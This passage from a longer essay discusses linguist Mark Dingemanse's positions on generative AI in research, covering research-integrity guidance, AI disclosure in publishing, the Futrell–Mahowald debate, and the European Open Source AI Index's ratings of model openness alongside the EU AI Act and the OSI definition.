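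The guidance's conditions hold up better than its description of the technology. In 2024 Dingemanse told staff that models rely on probabilistic prediction "instead of reasoning and understanding", and that nobody should therefore treat their output as trustworthy. But a proof that the checker Lean has accepted is trustworthy, whatever produced it. A better rule would require the researcher to have a way to check the output, and it would still exclude most unread literature reviews. *Revisiting generative AI in psycholinguistics*, the 2026 sequel to a blog post he cites in the guidance, describes the landscape as more or less identical to that of 2023, which is plainly wrong about what the models can do.

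### Submissions, slow science and word norms

Dingemanse sits on the advisory board of Language Science Press, an open-access publisher in linguistics, and co-edits one of its book series. When someone asked the board about AI in submissions, he recommended a clear policy that discourages authors from submitting synthetic text, without banning it, and invites them to uphold the values of research integrity. Language Science Press has a firmer rule, under which authors may use AI "only for assistance, but not for content creation". Editors need some rule like this because they can't judge an author's values from a manuscript. But the rule sorts uses into allowed and forbidden ones, an approach Dingemanse tries to move away from, and the line between them is blurry. For example, a model that suggests a counterexample both assists the author and contributes content.

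In his post on reproducibility, Dingemanse presents slow and reproducible science as a lesson in how to handle the lures of AI. Work is reproducible if someone else can run the same analysis on the same data and get the same result. Documenting each step takes researchers extra time at the start but saves others time later. A text generator is tempting because it gives a quick result, but that result may be hard to repeat.

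He gets a growing number of invitations to speak about language models and academic writing, and has also published his reply to one of them. The reply appears to rest on the same idea as the guidance, that writing is thinking. This idea is persuasive for the parts of a paper where authors work out what they believe, but less so for a data management plan.

Dingemanse applies these standards most specifically in his review of word norms. Norms are average ratings of words by many speakers, such as the age at which they learned each word, and psychologists use them to choose words for experiments. In a preprint revisiting a well-known English set, Green, Kong, Brysbaert and Keogh described AI-generated norms based on English as "of particular value for under-resourced languages". Dingemanse, who warns readers to expect snark, accuses them of looking at linguistic diversity through "rosy English-tinted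 glasses".

The preprint's idea has some basis. In 2016 Magdalena Łuniewska and colleagues collected age-of-acquisition ratings for 299 words in 25 languages and found that people learn them in a broadly similar order, but the words were all for things and actions that are easy to draw. English norms help little with the ideophones Dingemanse has spent years documenting, since English has few words like them. Researchers also can't tell where the English estimates fail unless they ask speakers of the other language, and a language is under-resourced largely because few researchers have done that. Scrupulousness requires at least a sample of real ratings, with the machine-made norms as a supplement.

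### The exchange with Futrell and Mahowald

Dingemanse took the argument to a wider audience in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes long articles with short commentaries by other researchers. In the long article, Futrell and Mahowald defend what they see as a middle position. They say language models don't replace linguistic theory but do show that a general-purpose learner can pick up grammatical structure from text, so linguists should study how.

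One obstacle is Noam Chomsky's old point that a grammatical sentence need not be a probable one. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The good sentence is 2⁶ = 64 times less likely because its words are rarer. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ only in their grammar. If a model has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects, then

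P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet),

even though the nearest noun is singular. GPT-2 prefers the correct verb in all but a few such cases, while people produce it about 85% of the time.

Dingemanse and Cuskley (2026), in *For robust research, center values, not technology*, reply that language models offer an "unprecedented opportunity to undermine all of these principles" of research integrity. Their best example is text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model used in thousands of papers between 2021 and 2023. After OpenAI withdrew it, nobody could repeat the work. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything, who had used it to argue that language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics, had to note that its replacement was "less sophisticated at understanding complex tasks". Dingemanse and Cuskley say the withdrawal was sudden, which is unfair because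 OpenAI gave about six months' notice, though that doesn't help someone who wants to check a result two years later.

They also question what the models' abilities show. Meta trained its Llama models partly on pirated books, including thousands of works in linguistics. They write that people would be less impressed by a child who mastered the Russian case system if the child had trained on nearly every description of it. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about human learning from a large commercial model, but it doesn't apply to small models that researchers train on text they have chosen.

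Futrell and Mahowald (2026) make those small models central to their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They estimate that training one at home costs about 36 cents in electricity. They accept that research should put values before technology, and say they recommend language models because the models are scientifically useful. They point to Pythia and OLMo, whose nonprofit developers have made the whole training process public, and to the researchers who now study how models work inside. In their view, critics too often assume that present limitations are permanent.

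The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since Dingemanse and Cuskley also think language models "deserve careful study". They disagree mainly about which models linguists use by default. Dingemanse and Cuskley complain that the field relies on proprietary models, while Futrell and Mahowald describe researchers who don't. Counting the models used in recent linguistics papers would show which description is more accurate, but neither side does this.

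In their acknowledgements, Futrell and Mahowald report using Claude and ChatGPT for "brainstorming, summarizing, and finding relevant literature", which is close to the use that started the argument in Dingemanse's session. They disclosed this use, as he asks, but did not include the prompts and versions needed to retrace the search.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosing what a model did lets readers judge the result for themselves, but it is only part of the test, and publishers don't rely on it alone either. Western University's *Scholarly publishers, authors, and the use of AI* compares the rules of Elsevier, Springer, Taylor & Francis, SAGE and Wiley. Taylor & Francis is the strictest and requires authors to declare every use, with the tool's name, version, purpose and rationale. Wiley recommends keeping a log. All five also prohibit authors from using unverified content or letting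 AI replace their own thinking.

Many authors don't comply, either. At 13 journals of the JAMA Network, declared AI use rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*. Actual use is probably higher. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, a post on a statistics blog, cites a test in which the detector Pangram flagged 14.9% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated. It flagged none of 306 abstracts from before language models, so its false alarm rate is probably below about 1%, and false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the flags. The comparison is rough because the two samples come from different sources.

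Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Editors often can't tell whether an author has used it. One editor quoted in Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) asks how editors are supposed to determine where a text came from, and adds that a machine wrote part of the editor's own note.

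Dingemanse's guidance contains a reply to the objection, because disclosure is only one of its conditions. An author who discloses using a model has been honest and partly transparent, but disclosure doesn't correct a false summary, turn the model's ghost references into real ones, or make the model's maker disinterested.

### Researchers who write in a second language

The objection on behalf of researchers whose first language isn't English is stronger. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists in 2023. Non-native speakers reported rejections because of their English about two and a half times as often as native speakers, and requests to improve it about 12 times as often. These researchers also seem to gain most from the new tools. The rise in output that Kusumegi and colleagues found was larger among adopters with Asian names at Asian institutions than among adopters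 at English-speaking ones.

Dingemanse, who is Dutch and publishes mostly in English, gives a partial answer in the Radboud University guidance. He allows people to look for alternative wordings and to learn from variations on their own text, and he remarks that colleagues are often happy to give feedback. Asking colleagues works well in a large Dutch university but much less well for someone with no fluent English speaker nearby. The idea that writing is thinking is also a much weaker objection here, because a researcher who has struggled through a draft in Portuguese has done the thinking before a model translates it.

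The five values can accommodate this better than his general advice does. Open Library of Humanities lets authors use AI for phrasing, dictation and translation, but does not accept work in which AI generated the main argument or methodology wholesale. Declaring a translation satisfies honesty, but scrupulousness is still a concern, because people who need a model to write their English may not notice when it has changed "may reduce" to "reduces". A bilingual colleague or a careful translation back into Portuguese could reveal the change.

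## How open AI companies' models are, and why it matters

Under the Radboud guidance, researchers who use generative AI should choose the most open models available, so someone has to assess how open each model is. Dingemanse's blog has little on this. When he writes about openness there, he mostly means open scholarship, as when he attacks Oxford University Press for tracking its users and for treating authors who share their own work as pirates. The DALL-E post is the most relevant, because outsiders can examine a biased dataset only if they know what is in it. He examines AI companies' openness in detail in his research with Andreas Liesenfeld, a colleague at Radboud University, which consists of two main papers and a public index.

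### The bar exam example

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In a 2024 Radboud University press release, *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Dingemanse remarks that such a result "may or may not be impressive depending on what is in the training data". Past questions and sample answers are easy to find online, so the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 recalled answers from its training data or applied the law to unfamiliar facts.

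Dingemanse compares this to sitting an exam in "open book" mode, which is a little unfair because a model can't look things up in its training data during an exam. It has only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these let it reproduce some passages word for word but not most. OpenAI also searched the training data for the exam questions and reported no overlap for the bar exam. But it searched for exact matches of short strings, which would miss a reworded question, and nobody outside the company could repeat the search.

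Outsiders can test some claims about a model without seeing its training data. The top-10% figure was inflated because OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with a group that included many people retaking the exam after failing it. Unsolved problems also make good tests, since no training data can contain their answers, and by 2026 models were solving some of them. Dingemanse's point applies best to exams and benchmarks with questions that circulate online.

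Openness also protects researchers from withdrawals like that of text-davinci-002. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) describe an earlier case in *Opening up ChatGPT*. OpenAI gave three days' notice before ending access to Codex, a programming model used in at least 100 research papers. It then let researchers apply to keep using Codex, but they still depended on the company's permission. A copy of the weights would have solved this problem, even if OpenAI had kept the training data secret. But the weights alone would be little help in judging the bar exam result, so it makes sense to ask which parts of a model are open.

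### Fourteen ratings

The 2023 paper rated 15 projects on 13 features. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) rated 46 systems billed as open (40 text generators and six image generators) on 14 features. They rated each feature open, partial or closed and linked every rating to public evidence, such as a code repository, a paper or a licence. Anyone can check the evidence and propose a correction. A company gets no credit for good records that it doesn't publish.

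Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate the method on two text generators. BloomZ comes from BigScience, a large research collaboration, and Llama 2 from Meta. Both developers described their models as open source.

| Feature | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | | |
| Source code | Code for training, tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Base model's training data | Detailed documentation | Vague mention of "publicly available sources" |
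| Base model's weights | Available | Available through a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | A documented public collection, xP3 | Over a million human comparisons, undisclosed |
| Instruction-tuned weights | Available | Available on request |
| **Documentation** | | |
| Code | Good, with active maintenance | None |
| Architecture | Several papers and a code repository | Less detail, scattered over websites and a preprint |
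| Preprint | Several, with details of the data and tuning | One, vague on both |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Several, including one on the carbon footprint | None |
| Model card (a standard summary of a model) | Detailed | Minimal, with nothing on training data |
| Data sheet (a standard description of a dataset) | Yes | None |
| **Access and licensing** | | |
| Software package | None | None |
| API (access for other programs) | Yes, through the service Petals | Yes, after signing up |
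| Licence | Open source for the code, with use restrictions on the weights | Meta's own, with restrictions |

To rank the models, they count open as 1, partial as 0.5 and closed as 0. A model's score is the sum of its ratings on 14 features, so the maximum is 14. A company that released both sets of weights and nothing else would get 2. BloomZ came near the top of the 2024 table and Llama 2 in the lower ranks. Llama 2's main contribution was its weights, which the authors consider the most inscrutable part of a model. People can use the weights to run and adapt a model, but they can't tell from billions of numbers what data it was trained on.

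Because the criteria are weighted equally, a model gets as many points for having a software package and an API as for disclosing both sets of training data, though only the disclosure helps anyone interpret an exam score. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest counting data more heavily where it matters most. This is reasonable, but the ranking partly depends on a choice of weights that the evidence can't settle.

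Dingemanse and Liesenfeld describe openness as "composite", because it has several parts, and "gradient", because each part comes in degrees. When introducing the current index, they compare openness to press freedom, which analysts assess by combining political, legal and cultural measures (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld 2025). A single score is useful for sorting a list, but someone choosing a model usually needs the ratings behind it.

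### What the 2024 survey found

A few systems, notably BloomZ, AmberChat and OLMo, were close to fully open. Roughly the bottom third shared little beyond their weights. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere were all in the lower ranks. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data, and peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared.

Companies announced models in blog posts with tables of benchmark scores, a practice that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call "release by blogpost". It helps with open-washing because the tables look scientific but leave out the detail that reviewers would ask for. The press then repeated the "open source" label. *Wired* and *Fortune* both used it for Llama 3 in headlines, though the model was no more open than Llama 2. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry that this draws funding away from truly open projects,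 which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect.

Secrecy about one model also affects models built on it, because a developer who uses Meta's weights can't document data that Meta never disclosed. Reusing data can cause problems even when its terms are clear. In 2023 Liesenfeld and colleagues found that the makers of Falcon, a model advertised for commercial use, had included data from Baize, whose creators had prohibited commercial use. Baize's creators had produced that data by having ChatGPT generate both sides of conversations.

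Stable Diffusion was by far the most open of the image generators. Auditors could examine LAION, the public collection of images behind it, and found misogyny, pornography and harmful stereotypes. This is good evidence that disclosure helps outsiders find problems, but it also shows why companies avoid it. Critics and copyright lawyers have much less evidence to use against a developer that says nothing about its images. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse infer that companies are vague for this reason. They have no internal documents to prove it, though the incentive certainly exists.

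### The index in 2026

The European Open Source AI Index has publicly ranked models by openness since July 2023, and took its current name when it relaunched in February 2025. It now also covers models for code, video and audio. Its 14 features include whether developers document the hardware they trained on.

The list of August 27, 2026 has about 120 entries. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, comes first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo. DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 are all in the bottom half, and Alibaba's Qwen is among the last ten. The broad pattern is therefore the same as in 2024, although the leading companies have changed. Claude and Gemini are absent because the index focuses on models whose makers claim some openness, so a model low on the list isn't necessarily less open than those two.

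Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, ranks last in the European Open Source AI Index. Proton calls it open source, but the index's reviewers found nothing open about it in August 2025. Lumo is an easy case because its score is so far from Proton's claim. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, is less clear. In a post, the index's editors call it the "original sin" of open-washing, yet it ranks in the top third. The score measures how much a developer has released, so deciding whether the developer is open-washing also requires judging what it claimed.

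### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The open-source label also has legal value. A February 2024 draft of the EU AI Act exempted open-source models from some documentation duties. Based on that draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that companies would use an open licence to escape scrutiny and would lobby for a weak definition of open source.

The final Act keeps the exemption in Article 53. Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025,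 and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

This definition confirms part of the authors' fear, because a company can meet it without releasing its training data or training code. But two limits make the exemption less attractive to the largest companies. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that restrict use according to a company's number of users. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama doesn't qualify even if Meta calls it open source.

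The exemption also deprives the public of less information than the 2024 paper implies. Every provider has to publish the training summary, and the full documentation goes to regulators on request. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse present the summary as something open-source providers publish in place of full documentation. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains in the summary. This is much less than releasing the data, but a phrase like Meta's "publicly available sources" would no longer be enough.

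Companies still have an incentive to open-wash models below the systemic-risk threshold, and European policy may be strengthening it. On June 3, 2026, the Commission published an Open Source Strategy that gives open source a central place (Muto, 2026, *The EU Open Source Policy*). Companies gain more from calling their models open source when governments favour open source.

### The dispute over a yes-or-no definition

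The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves open-source software licences, invited Liesenfeld and Dingemanse to present their method while it was working out what "open source" should mean for AI. The initiative's *Opening up ChatGPT* summarises their webinar. Unlike their method, the definition the initiative published in October 2024 is one that a system either meets or doesn't. The developer has to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one, but doesn't have to release all of the data.

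The initiative's reasons are mainly legal. Laws that allow developers to train on a text often don't allow them to republish it, and privacy law protects material such as medical records. If the definition required all the data, a hospital that trained a diagnostic model on patient files could never make the model open source, however much else it shared. A yes-or-no rule also has a practical advantage, because programmers need to know whether a licence permits a use, and they can't tell that from a label like "fairly open".

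Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that judging openness by any single criterion is misleading. In their survey, almost half of the text generators looked open when judged by weights alone, but only a handful did when judged by instruction-tuning data. They expect companies to lobby for whichever criterion is easiest to meet. They regard full disclosure of data as a key to meaningful openness, and an unfinished article on the European Open Source AI Index goes further by insisting in its heading on full access to the data sources.

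Their own survey partly supports the initiative, though. Even the most open models in it came with descriptions of the training data rather than the data itself, sometimes because of licences. The authors also accept that some material, such as images of child abuse, needs to be assessed out of public view. The two sides are closer than they seem, because the initiative's definition also excludes companies that release only weights. The initiative found that OLMo met its definition and Llama 2 did not.

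BloomZ shows the real difference between the index and the official definition. The licence for its weights prohibits harmful uses, and the initiative doesn't accept restrictions on use, so one of the highest-ranked models in the index isn't open source under the definition. This hardly matters to someone studying the model, but it may be decisive for someone building a product. A government could sensibly use the definition to decide which models can be called open source, and the ratings to decide what companies must disclose. The terms are still changing. According to *Open source in the AI age*, a post on a legal forum, G7 digital ministers approved a "shared language" for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the initiative.

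### What openness can't do

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat AI safety as mostly a pretext for secrecy, which is too dismissive when it comes to weights. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards, which is a greater danger with the models of 2026 than with Llama 2. Safety is a much weaker reason for refusing to describe the training data. Combining everything into one score obscures this difference, because publishing a dangerous model's weights raises its score just as documenting its data does. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates models, avoids this problem in its openness index by plotting availability and transparency separately.

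A more philosophical objection concerns the word "openness". In *Domesticating robots, domesticating language*, Buono (2026) uses an ethnography of a robotics experiment to examine what openness means when people interact with language models. Buono finds a "hylomorphic paradox" in it, a term that refers to Aristotle's idea that things consist of matter and the form given to it. A chatbot can seem open because it will respond to almost anything, even though its developer has already shaped how it responds. The paradox doesn't undermine the index, which measures disclosure, a different kind of openness. But it is a reason to care whether developers release their instruction-tuning data, which would let outsiders see some of that shaping.

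The most serious objection is that open AI doesn't by itself reduce the concentration of power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) make this argument in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They grant that open AI can offer transparency, reuse and the ability to build on existing models, but argue that large companies still control much of the computing power, data and software that AI depends on. Someone who downloads every file behind OLMo still needs many expensive chips to retrain it. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) also lists "Openness is not an easy fix" among its eight claims.

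Dingemanse and his co-authors largely agree. In their 2023 paper, they complain of a growing "compute divide" between universities and a few firms, and concede that openness is "not the full solution". In Radboud University's *ChatGPT en alternatieven*, Dingemanse says that open models at least let people "take a look under the hood".

A recent model release complicates the argument about power. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a report by a British open-technology organisation, agrees with Liesenfeld and Dingemanse that Llama 2 was never open source. But it describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, released with open weights in July 2026, as a challenger to the best frontier model. If that is right, companies that can't afford to train such a model can still run one on hardware they rent or own, without depending on a single supplier. They need only the weights for this, the part that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse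 find least informative, and don't need to know anything about the training data.
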